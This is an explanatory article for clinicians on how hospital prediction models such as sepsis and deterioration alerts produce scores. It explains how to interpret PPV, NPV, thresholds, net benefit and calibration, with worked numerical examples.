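# What clinicians need to know before trusting a clinical prediction model

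## Hospital prediction models and the figures that describe them

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that the patient has a certain condition now or will have a certain outcome later. Statisticians call the condition or outcome "the event". In hospitals the event is often sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail), sudden deterioration on the ward, delirium, readmission or death. Some prediction models are simple enough to work out on paper. Barnett and White's *Prediction explainer* gives the established example of the Framingham Risk Score, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. The hospital models discussed here run automatically inside the electronic health record, and nurses and doctors usually see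 only their output.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive software built into their health record in 2024. Their definition includes software that predicts missed appointments, but about 92% of the hospitals with any predictive software used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Four in five got at least some of their predictive software from the company that supplies their health record, so the people who respond to a model's alerts mostly work for a different organisation from the people who built it.

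### From the record to a score

These models use data that staff have already entered or machines have already measured. The Epic Deterioration Index, made by the health record company Epic Systems, draws on 31 clinical measures, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024). *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes how Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch combines facts that stay fixed during a hospital stay, such as age and earlier illnesses, with facts that change, such as laboratory results, vital signs and drugs given. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the CONCERN system uses how often and when nurses assess a patient, on the reasoning that nurses watch more closely when something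 worries them.

Logistic regression is the plainest way to get from inputs to a probability. Each input x has a weight b, which the developers estimated from the records of past patients. The software adds up the weighted inputs:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of −3 gives a probability of about 5%, and a sum of −2 gives about 12%. The Epic Deterioration Index uses a variant of this method. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. A clinician could in principle follow the arithmetic of a logistic regression, but could hardly follow that of the trees.

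A model's score also depends on how the data are collected and prepared before they reach the formula. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes these steps for CHARTwatch, a deterioration model on the general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Every hour a script fetches the list of current patients with their age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs. Raw records contain impossible values (the training data included a body temperature of 6,932 °C), so the software trims extremes. If nobody has taken a new measurement, the software carries the last one forward, so a new score may rest on yesterday's blood test. If there is no earlier measurement either, it fills in an average. If the hourly fetch fails, the model can use data up to three hours old.

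Not every score is a probability. Epic's sepsis model produces a score from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a higher risk, but Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the score is not an absolute probability. A patient with a score of 40 does not have a 40% chance of sepsis, although the scale could be read that way.

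### What the nurse or doctor sees

The software flags a patient whose score reaches the alert threshold, which hospitals commonly choose themselves. Stanford Hospital set it at 65 for the Epic Deterioration Index. In Toronto, the developers asked clinicians how many false alerts they would accept, and the clinicians recommended two for every true one. At that ratio, about 33% of alerts are correct. The developers aimed slightly higher, at 40%.

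In an April 2026 update, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) gave the wording of the message that its adult deterioration model sends to a charge nurse's phone. The message contains the patient's identity and bed, a statement that the patient "is at HIGH risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours", and the time of the calculation. It doesn't include a probability, the threshold, or how often a HIGH rating turns out to be wrong.

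Other hospitals deliver the result differently. At Stanford, the alert went to both the nurse and the physician, with instructions to hold a structured huddle and go through a checklist of possible causes. CHARTwatch pages the doctors and the charge nurse about high-risk patients. It also shows every patient's risk group (high, medium or low) on the doctors' work list and emails the groups twice a day to the charge nurses, who try to assign the sickest patients to the most experienced staff. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the protocol for the CONCERN trial, describes a coloured icon in a column of the patient list, which staff see when they look at the list, without being interrupted.

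### Scoring once and scoring continuously

Some models score a patient once, and later events do not change the score. PRE-DELIRIC, which predicts delirium in intensive care, uses ten predictors from the first 24 hours after admission to the unit. *International validation of the delirium prediction model for ICU patients (PREDELIRIC)* lists them: age, a severity score, urgency of admission, category of admission, infection, coma, sedation, morphine use, blood urea and metabolic acidosis. *External validation and comparison of two delirium prediction models* describes a related model that also scores the patient once, using nine predictors available at admission.

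Other models rescore throughout the patient's stay. Researchers call the two types static and dynamic. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a systematic review of models for intensive care, counted 17 studies that used dynamic models. Both Epic models produce a new score every 15 minutes, or 96 a day. Duke's deterioration model rescores every 20 minutes, and CHARTwatch does so every hour. Rescoring can catch a patient who was well in the morning and is failing by the afternoon, but it also creates many more chances for a false alarm.

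Hospitals therefore suppress repeat alerts. Duke University Hospital's software blocks further pages about a patient for six hours after a page, and CHARTwatch does so for 48 hours. Even so, by mid-April 2026 Duke's model had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays, an average of nearly three for each of those stays.

### The two-by-two table

Once a threshold is set, each patient falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the software flagged them and whether the event happened. Nearly all the figures in a model's documentation come from the number of patients in each group. Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the event, using a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

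| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 true positives | 95 false positives | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the patients being scored who have, or will have, the event: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Each is calculated within one column of the table, which requires already knowing who had the event.

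A clinician at the bedside does not yet know whether the patient will have the event, and so needs to read along the rows. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the event, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it, here 855 of 865, or about 99%. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain that sensitivity and specificity work backward from the outcome, while the predictive values work forward from the model's output, which makes them more useful in the clinic.

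In this example, seven in ten alerts are wrong, though people who hear "80% sensitive and 90% specific" may well expect most to be right. Patients without the event outnumber the others by 19 to 1, so the 10% of them who trigger a false alert outnumber the 80% of patients with the event who trigger a true one. An alert still raises a patient's chance of the event from 5% to 30%, and the absence of one lowers it to just over 1%. The 99% NPV is less impressive than it tends to seem, because 95% of these patients would not have the event anyway.

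If anything, the invented hospital's PPV is high. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found PPVs between 13% and 26% at four American health systems when each system's threshold was set to give a sensitivity of 60%.

Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is a poor guide when events are rare. The model here classifies 895 of 1,000 patients correctly, so its accuracy is 89.5%. A model that never flagged anybody would be 95% accurate but would miss every event. The teaching chapter *Evaluating Models* notes that when the prevalence of pancreatic cancer is 0.1%, a program that always answers "no cancer" is 99.9% accurate.

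All four cells apply to one threshold and one group of patients, and the counts change if either does. They also depend on what is being counted. If a model scores each patient once, each patient counts once. If it rescores patients, an evaluator can count each hospital stay once, usually by its highest score (patient-level evaluation), or count every score and check whether the event followed within some number of hours (prediction-level evaluation). Wong and colleagues found that the typical patient had 11 scores at one health system and 93 at another, so prediction-level counts can be far larger. The PPV can also be much lower. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the same hospital stays both ways, the PPV was 14.5% by patient and 4% by prediction. Clinicians therefore need to know which method produced the PPV quoted for a continuously scoring model.

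Developers most readily quote the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not come from this table. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The example contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.85 would mean that the patient with the event has the higher score in 40,375 of them. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC pools the ranking across all possible thresholds, so a hospital that alerts at 25 could quote the same value as one that alerts at 65. It also does not give the number of false alarms, because comparing patients in pairs leaves out how many have the event and how many do not.

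The AUC also does not measure whether the probabilities are the right size. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would make even a woman at extreme risk seem safe, yet leave the AUC unchanged. Checking calibration would reveal the error. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so that of patients given a 20% risk, about 20% have the event. *Discrimination and Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), a guide for doctors who read the medical literature, calls for both good ranking and good calibration.

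### What a clinician can ask about a model

When a nurse's phone shows HIGH for a patient, she first wants to know whether to believe it. Measures of performance at the alert threshold help her judge. The PPV is the probability that an alert is right, and the NPV is the probability that a patient with no alert is correctly left unflagged. Sensitivity shows what share of the patients in trouble the software will miss, and so how far she can rely on it to find them. In the interviews reported in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians found an AUC hard to use without context, and some asked for sensitivity and specificity with the corresponding thresholds. One said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be bad for the question at hand.

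Finding out whether those figures hold on the nurse's ward requires validation, which means testing the finished model. Barnett and White warn that testing a model on the same patients whose data were used to build it will probably overestimate its accuracy, and they recommend looking for external validation, which uses patients from other places or periods. The most relevant test for the nurse is local validation, at her own hospital, but she may have trouble finding out whether anyone has done it. Chang and colleagues addressed their survey to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, and at 15% of the hospitals with predictive software, that person did not know whether anyone had evaluated it for accuracy.

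Training details cover the patients whose records the developers used, the inputs, and the exact definition of the event the model predicts. Clinicians can use them to judge whether the model suits their patient and what an alert predicts. In the Epic Deterioration Index, "deterioration" means a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac or respiratory arrest, or death. The Toronto team trained CHARTwatch on intensive care transfers, palliative care transfers and deaths, but evaluated it only on intensive care transfers and deaths.

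A model that performs well across a thousand patients can still give an uncertain estimate for one of them. An uncertainty interval can show this by giving a range of plausible values around that patient's estimated risk. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) describes 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk, trained with varying data and modelling choices and all applied to the same 100 patients. It concludes that individual estimates are far more uncertain than people often assume, even when the model performs well on the group.

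Several kinds of evidence help show which of these facts matter in practice. The link between prevalence and false alarms is mathematical and needs no trial to establish it. Validation studies count a model's correct and incorrect predictions among patients in working hospitals. Interviews and surveys record what clinicians say they want to know, and experiments test whether clinicians understand that information and, separately, whether they make better decisions with it. Audits of model documentation check how much of the information developers documented, including where a label or government rule calls for it.

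## How thresholds and prevalence change the meaning of an alert

The 30% PPV in the worked example depends on the model, the patients and the alert threshold. A hospital could run the same software on two units and find that alerts are right two times in three on one and about one time in thirteen on the other. A clinician who knows the short calculation behind this difference can tell what else they need to know when someone quotes only a sensitivity.

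### Prevalence and Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the rule for turning a conditional probability round. Here it converts the probability of an alert given the event (sensitivity) into the probability of the event given an alert (PPV). Write Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and P for prevalence. Patients with the event make up a share P of the total, and the model flags a share Se of them, so true positives are Se × P of all patients. The other patients, 1 − P, do not have the event, and the model wrongly flags 1 − Sp of them, so false positives are (1 − Sp) × (1 − P). The PPV is the true positives divided by everyone flagged:

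PPV = Se × P / [Se × P + (1 − Sp) × (1 − P)]

The same reasoning about the unflagged patients gives:

NPV = Sp × (1 − P) / [Sp × (1 − P) + (1 − Se) × P]

The table below keeps sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 90% and changes only the prevalence. The counts are for 1,000 patients.

| Prevalence | True alerts | False alerts | PPV | Missed cases | NPV | Event-free anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
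| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% | 2 | 99.8% | 99% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 | 98.8% | 95% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 | 94.7% | 80% |

The number of false alerts changes fairly little, because even at 20% prevalence most patients do not have the event. The number of true alerts rises from 8 at 1% prevalence to 160 at 20% because more patients have the event, not because the model is better. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis testing, likewise points out that for any given sensitivity and specificity, prevalence determines how many cases are missed and how many patients are treated needlessly.

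The calculation is quicker in odds. The likelihood ratio of an alert is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. Multiplying the odds of the event before the alert by 8 gives the odds after it. Odds of 1 to 19 (a 5% risk) become 8 to 19, or 30%. Odds of 1 to 4 (20%) become 2 to 1, or 67%. A nurse who knows that these events are more common in her unit than in the rest of the hospital can therefore expect more of her alerts to be right than the hospital-wide PPV suggests. She should be more careful about raising the estimate for one patient who looks ill, because the model has probably already used the fast pulse and low blood pressure that worry her. Counting them twice would overstate the risk.

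Prevalence also depends on what the evaluators count. Fewer patients deteriorate in the next 12 hours than at some point during their stay, so a shorter prediction window means a lower prevalence and, other things equal, a lower PPV. This is probably part of the reason Tuttle and colleagues found a much lower PPV by prediction than by patient.

### When a high NPV means little

The NPV rises as the event becomes rarer, to a high of 99.8% at 1% prevalence, where it is also least informative to a clinician. At that prevalence, 99% of patients would be event-free even without the model. Among patients with no alert, the figure is 99.8%, or 8 more per 1,000. If staff already considered a 1% risk too low to act on, this difference won't change what they do.

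A poor model can also have a high NPV, which its vendor could truthfully advertise. One example is a model with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 80%, again at 1% prevalence. Among 1,000 patients, 10 have the event, and the model misses 7 of them. It correctly leaves 792 others unflagged, so its NPV is 792 / 799, or 99.1%.

The usefulness of an NPV depends on how far the risk that remains without an alert (1 − NPV) falls below the prevalence. For the poor model, the risk falls only from 1% to 0.9%. The Canadian Syncope Risk Score, which emergency doctors can use for people who have fainted, does much better. *Knowledge translation of prediction rules* gives its sensitivity as 93% and its specificity as 56% at the suggested threshold, in a population where 3.6% go on to have a serious adverse event. These figures imply an NPV of 99.5%, close to the poor model's 99.1%, but patients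 whom the score does not flag have a risk of about 0.5%, down from 3.6%. However, the score flags about 460 of every 1,000 patients, and only about 7% of those have the event.

*Knowledge translation of prediction rules* argues that readers need the underlying risk as well as the predictive value. It recommends reporting counts per 1,000 patients, which show both.

### Moving the alert threshold

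A hospital can't easily change how many of its patients have the event, but it can usually change the alert threshold. Suppose the hospital with 5% prevalence raises the threshold until sensitivity falls to 50% and specificity rises to 97%. For 1,000 patients, the averages are:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| True alerts | 40 | 25 |
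| False alerts | 95 | 28.5 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 25 |
| PPV | 30% | 47% |
| NPV | 98.8% | 97.4% |
| Patients checked per true case | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The last row, 1 / PPV, is the number of flagged patients staff must check to find one with the event. A charge nurse can use it to judge the workload. At the higher threshold, staff check far fewer patients and nearly half of those they check have the event, but the software misses 25 cases instead of 10. The NPV falls by just over one percentage point, even though the number of missed cases more than doubles.

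Choosing between the two columns requires looking at the patients whose scores lie between the two thresholds. On average there are 81.5 of them, and 15 have the event, so their risk is about 18%, which the overall PPVs of 30% and 47% do not show. Raising the threshold means that the software stops flagging these patients. Whether that is sensible depends on how burdensome a check is and what it can prevent.

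Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) write in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that "there is no such thing as 'the' sensitivity of a risk model", yet they find that researchers often report a sensitivity without its threshold. The three myths are that risk groups are more useful than the risks themselves, that a statistician can calculate the best threshold from the data, and that the threshold is part of the model. They object to risk groups because everyone in a group appears to have the same risk, and a woman with a 30% risk of cancer may be labelled "low-risk" because the threshold is 31%. They accept that risk groups tied to recommended actions help in emergencies, when there is little time for such distinctions. Many hospital alerts are meant for these situations.

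### Statistical rules for setting a threshold

Developers often use a statistical rule to choose the threshold. A popular one maximizes the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Another minimizes the number of misclassified patients. Each rule includes an unstated judgment about how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case.

In the hospital with 50 events and 950 non-events, one more true alert raises sensitivity by 1/50 and one more false alert lowers specificity by 1/950. The Youden index therefore improves as long as each extra true alert brings fewer than 19 extra false alerts. At 1% prevalence the limit would be 99, and at 20% it would be 4. This limit depends only on how common the event is, not on how dangerous it is to miss or how much trouble a false alarm causes.

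Minimizing misclassification treats every error as equally bad. The lower threshold produces 105 errors (95 false alerts and 10 missed cases), the higher one produces 53.5, and switching the software off produces 50, all of them missed cases. A hospital that followed this rule would therefore turn the alerts off. If it used the Youden index instead, it would choose the lower threshold, which scores 0.70 against 0.47 for the higher one. Wynants and colleagues add that a threshold chosen in this way varies with the sample, so another set of patients from the same population could yield a different "optimal" value.

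### Thresholds based on harms and benefits

The alternative starts from what happens to patients. Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who has the event, and H the harm of acting on one who does not. If a patient's risk is p, acting does more good than harm on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The two sides are equal at the decision threshold:

t = H / (H + B)

Wynants and colleagues work this out for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness. They put this at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors find and treat, 5 for a woman who has an unnecessary operation and 0 for a woman correctly left alone. Finding a cancer is therefore worth 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. They then compare it with other thresholds in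 a dataset where 41% of the tumours were malignant:

| Threshold | Reason for choosing it | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Harms and benefits | 98% | 61% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | Shown for comparison | 97% | 70% | 69% | 97% |
| 20% | Shown for comparison | 93% | 80% | 76% | 94% |
| 31% | Fewest misclassifications | 88% | 85% | 80% | 91% |
| 41% | Equal to the prevalence | 83% | 88% | 83% | 88% |
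| 50% | Shown for comparison | 76% | 90% | 85% | 85% |

In 1,000 such women, raising the threshold from 6% to 31% would spare about 140 of them an unnecessary operation but miss about 40 more cancers. By the paper's estimates, finding one cancer is worth 16 unnecessary operations, so the 31% threshold is much worse than the 6% threshold, even though it classifies the most women correctly.

The method's main weakness, as Wynants and colleagues concede, is that reliable estimates of harms and benefits are rarely available and may not hold elsewhere. Where specialists have long waiting lists, for instance, a false positive does more harm because it delays somebody who needs care. They also point out that the right threshold depends on the action, since surgery calls for a higher risk than a scan. Similarly, a nurse may reasonably check on a hospital patient with a 5% risk of sepsis, but a doctor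 would want a higher risk before starting powerful antibiotics, so a single alert threshold cannot suit both.

The right threshold also depends on how well treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The threshold for giving the drug is a 10% risk, where benefit equals harm, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. An alert for a condition that staff can do little about would therefore need a much higher threshold than one for a condition that responds well to early treatment.

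Doctors can often settle on a usable range of thresholds without drawing up a table of harms. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, give the example of a urologist who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which implies a threshold of 10%. He thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because biopsy causes infection in about 4% of men, and he can't imagine many patients refusing one at a risk above 20%. That gives a range of 5% to 20%, within which patients and doctors may reasonably differ.

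If a model's output is an accurate probability, the hospital can set the alert threshold equal to the decision threshold. If the output is a score, as with Epic's sepsis model, the hospital has to use its own data to find the matching score. For a decision threshold of 10%, that is the score at which about 10% of patients have the event, not necessarily a score of 10.

### Net benefit

Once there is a decision threshold, it can serve to judge the whole model. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, per patient scored:

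Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and n is the number of patients. The weight t/(1 − t) is the decision threshold expressed as odds. At t = 10% the weight is 1/9, so nine false alerts cancel out one true alert. At t = 30% it is 3/7, so a little over two false alerts cancel out one true alert.

For the 5% table at the lower alert threshold, net benefit at t = 10% is 40/1,000 − (95/1,000) × 1/9 = 0.029. Vickers and colleagues explain that net benefit is measured in true positives, so this result is equivalent to finding 29 patients with the event per 1,000 with no false alarms. At t = 30%, net benefit is 40/1,000 − (95/1,000) × 3/7 = −0.001, slightly worse than having no alert. The next table adds the higher alert threshold and the strategies of acting on everyone and acting on no one, all per 1,000 patients.

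| Strategy | Net benefit at t = 10% | Net benefit at t = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Follow alerts, lower threshold | 29.4 | −0.7 |
| Follow alerts, higher threshold | 21.8 | 12.8 |
| Act on everyone | −55.6 | −357.1 |
| Act on nobody | 0 | 0 |

The lower alert threshold is better for staff who would act at a 10% risk, and the higher one is better for staff who would act only at 30%. The better choice switches at about 18%, which is the risk among patients whose scores fall between the two alert thresholds. A decision curve plots net benefit against t, and the strategy with the highest line at a given t is best for people who would act at that risk.

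Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives a simple explanation of the negative result at 30%. Let s be the share of patients whom the model flags. The true positives per patient are s × PPV and the false positives are s × (1 − PPV). Putting these into the formula and simplifying gives:

Net benefit = s × (PPV − t) / (1 − t)

Since s and 1 − t are both positive, net benefit is above zero only when the PPV exceeds t. The lower alert threshold has a PPV of 29.6%, so its net benefit at t = 30% is slightly negative. This means the patients it flags are, on average, not at high enough risk to justify the action.

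Hoessly proves a matching result for the comparison with acting on everyone. Using the model is better only if the event rate among unflagged patients, which is 1 − NPV, is below t. Otherwise, those patients needed the action too. In a prostate cancer example from Vickers and colleagues, a hypothetical blood marker flags 72 of 100 men, including 22 of the 25 with high-grade cancer. Three of the 28 unflagged men (10.7%) have high-grade cancer, so biopsying every man is better than using the marker at thresholds below about 11%, as the decision curve shows.

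Following an alert is better than acting on everyone or on nobody if the decision threshold, the risk at which staff would act, lies between 1 − NPV and the PPV. At 5% prevalence, that range is about 1.2% to 30% for the lower alert threshold and 2.6% to 47% for the higher one. At 1% prevalence, the model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is useful only for actions with a decision threshold between 0.2% and 7%.

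The formula also shows why asking clinicians how many false alerts they will tolerate can be misleading. The clinicians in Toronto who recommended two false alerts for every true one were describing a PPV of 33%. If they meant that this was the worst ratio they would accept for any group of patients, their decision threshold was 33%, and an alert threshold that produced a PPV of exactly 33% would have a net benefit of zero. Checking the highest-scoring patients would be worthwhile, but checking those just above the alert threshold would cancel out the gain. A hospital that asks this question should find out whether the answer describes the average alert or the least certain one.

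Net benefit assumes that staff act on the alerts and leave other patients alone, though Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that real practice is messier. Because it averages over all patients, it can also hide harm to some groups. Hoessly constructs an example of 50 men and 50 women in which a model has a higher net benefit at a 50% threshold than acting on everyone or on nobody. Only 40% of the flagged men have the event, so men would be better off if staff acted on none of them. Among the unflagged women, 60% have the event, so women would be better off if staff acted on all of them.

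Few clinicians are likely to read decision curves. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues recall a respected epidemiologist who said he had found no more than a couple of people in the world who could explain them. To use Hoessly's version, a nurse or doctor needs only the PPV, the event rate without an alert, and a rough idea of the risk at which they would act.

### The dispute over predictive values

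Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, takes this reasoning to its conclusion: "Sensitivity and specificity do not inform clinical decisions." Manski, an economist, objects that both figures are conditional on whether the patient is ill, which the clinician doesn't yet know. To choose a treatment, the clinician needs to know only which side of the decision threshold the patient's risk lies on. He objects to the ROC curve, and so to the AUC, for the same reason. He suggests that researchers keep reporting sensitivity and specificity partly because they are easier to measure than predictive values. Researchers can estimate them in special groups of patients whose true condition they know, whereas predictive values require a representative sample of the patients who will take the test.

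The argument for reporting sensitivity and specificity is that they still apply where prevalence differs. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat them as "inherently stable" for practical purposes and notes that predictive values change with prevalence. The first table in this section illustrates this. If a hospital measured a PPV of 67% on a unit with 20% prevalence, reporting that figure would badly mislead a colleague on a unit with 1% prevalence. If it gave her the sensitivity and specificity instead, she could use her own unit's prevalence to calculate a PPV of 7%.

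That works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and often they don't. Suppose a model sorts patients into two groups, with risks of 2% and 30%, and flags the higher-risk group. Suppose also that those risks are exactly right on two wards that differ only in how many patients belong to each group.

| Per 1,000 patients | Ward with 100 at high risk | Ward with 500 at high risk |
|---|---|---|
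| Prevalence | 4.8% | 16% |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 94% |
| Specificity | 93% | 58% |
| PPV | 30% | 30% |
| NPV | 98% | 98% |

In this example, the predictive values are the same on both wards, but sensitivity and specificity differ. Applying Bayes' theorem with the first ward's sensitivity and specificity and the second ward's prevalence would give a PPV of 62%, twice the true figure. The example is extreme, because a model with many risk levels would usually have a somewhat different PPV on each ward. But it shows that treating sensitivity and specificity as stable requires an assumption about the patients, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

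Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, gives an account of when the assumption holds. In diagnosis, the inputs are often effects of the disease, such as a high temperature in pneumonia. If a hospital sees more pneumonia, the temperatures of the patients who have it need not change, so sensitivity and specificity stay the same while the risk of pneumonia at a given temperature rises. In prognosis, the inputs, such as age when predicting death, are often causes of the outcome or at least come before it. A hospital with older patients then has more deaths, but the risk at each age can stay the same. In that case the predicted risks remain accurate, while sensitivity, specificity and the AUC change, as on the two imaginary wards.

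Van Amsterdam tested part of this theory on 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models. As the theory predicts, the change in AUC from the original study to the later one varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But the diagnostic result came from only 16 validations of 11 models, and he had no data to test whether the predicted risks stayed accurate. He also acknowledges that many models use both causes and effects of a condition as predictors. Hospital alerts probably do too. A sepsis model, for example, may use fever, an effect of infection, alongside age and earlier illnesses, which make infection more likely or more dangerous. There is no reason to expect either set of figures to stay fixed for such a model.

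Research on diagnostic tests in general supports this. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, but sensitivity followed no consistent pattern. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why this happens. Most diseases range from mild to severe, and a test errs most often on people near the line between having the disease and not having it. A study that compares obviously sick patients with obviously healthy ones includes few such people, so the test looks more accurate than it will be in ordinary use.

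In one illustration, a family doctor wants to use a test for bacterial infection in a practice where 10% of patients with respiratory symptoms have one. One study compared patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. With these figures, Bayes' theorem gives the doctor a positive predictive value of 78%. Another study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which give a positive predictive value of 50%. The first answer was far too high even though the doctor used the correct prevalence both times.

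Manski is right that a nurse deciding about one patient needs the PPV if there is an alert and 1 − NPV if there is none. He goes too far when the question is how much a ward can rely on the software to find its sick patients. When the example hospital raised its alert threshold, the NPV fell from 98.8% to 97.4%, and only the sensitivity, or a count of missed cases, made it obvious that the software now missed half of the events. Those who defend sensitivity and specificity are right that a PPV from elsewhere can be badly wrong, but recalculating it for the local prevalence, as they propose, corrects only part of the error.

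A PPV avoids both problems if it is measured on the clinician's own unit at the current alert threshold and reported with the prevalence and the number of missed cases. Where nobody has measured one, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. Manski recommends calculating predictive values for the lowest and highest plausible prevalence. With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a prevalence between 2% and 8%, the PPV lies between 14% and 41%. Even that range is too narrow if the unit's patients differ in kind from those in the original study, because the calculation uses that study's sensitivity and specificity.

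## Calibration and the uncertainty of a single prediction

A PPV describes all patients above the alert threshold as a group. Some software also shows a percentage for each patient, and some hospitals set the alert at a particular risk, such as 10%. Clinicians then need to know whether a predicted risk of 20% is accurate. Anyone with enough records can check this for a group of patients given that prediction by counting how many had the event, but nobody can check it for a single patient, because she either has the event or doesn't.

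### Calibration in a group of patients

Suppose a model gives each of 500 patients on a ward a 20% risk of an event. About 100 of them should have the event, but only 50 do, so a predicted risk of 20% on this ward corresponds to an actual risk of about 10%. The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E ratio) is the number of events that happened divided by the sum of the predicted risks, here 50/100, or 0.5. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk on average, and a ratio above 1 means it underestimates risk.

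Halving every predicted risk would bring the ratio to 1. It would not change the AUC, because patients would stay in the same order.

The O:E ratio can look perfect when errors in opposite directions cancel out. A calibration curve shows such errors by plotting the predicted risk on the horizontal axis against the observed share of patients with the event on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, the curve follows the diagonal. The model overestimates risk where the curve runs below the diagonal and underestimates risk where it runs above. Evaluators either fit a smooth curve or plot one point for each of five or ten groups of patients. Van Calster and colleagues prefer the smooth curve, because a group can contain patients with very different predicted risks.

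Two numbers describe the most common departures from the diagonal. Both use log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the scale on which logistic regression adds up its inputs. The calibration intercept is the amount an evaluator would have to add to every patient's predicted log-odds to make the expected number of events match the observed number. Its target is 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk overall. The calibration slope, whose target is 1, measures whether the predictions are spread too widely or too narrowly. A slope below 1 means high predictions are too high and low predictions are too low, and a slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together. The next table shows the actual risk for three predictions in each case. The rows for the slope assume that a prediction of 20% is correct.

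| Departure | Predicted 5% | Predicted 20% | Predicted 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept −0.81 (overestimation) | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Intercept +0.81 (underestimation) | 11% | 36% | 77% |
| Slope 0.5 (too extreme) | 10% | 20% | 38% |
| Slope 1.5 (too timid) | 2% | 20% | 79% |

When a model's calibration slope is 0.5, its high scores overstate the risk and its low scores understate it, so a clinician may be alarmed or reassured without good reason. Overfitting often causes this. It happens when developers use a method too complex for the amount of data they have, so the model learns random noise in the records as if it were a pattern.

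Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model of coronary artery disease developed on patients from 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. When researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the calibration intercept was −1.04 and the calibration slope was 0.63, so the predicted risks were both too high and too extreme. The disease was more common in Innsbruck, at 44%, so a doctor there might have expected the predictions to be too low. Comparing prevalences is therefore not a safe substitute for checking calibration.

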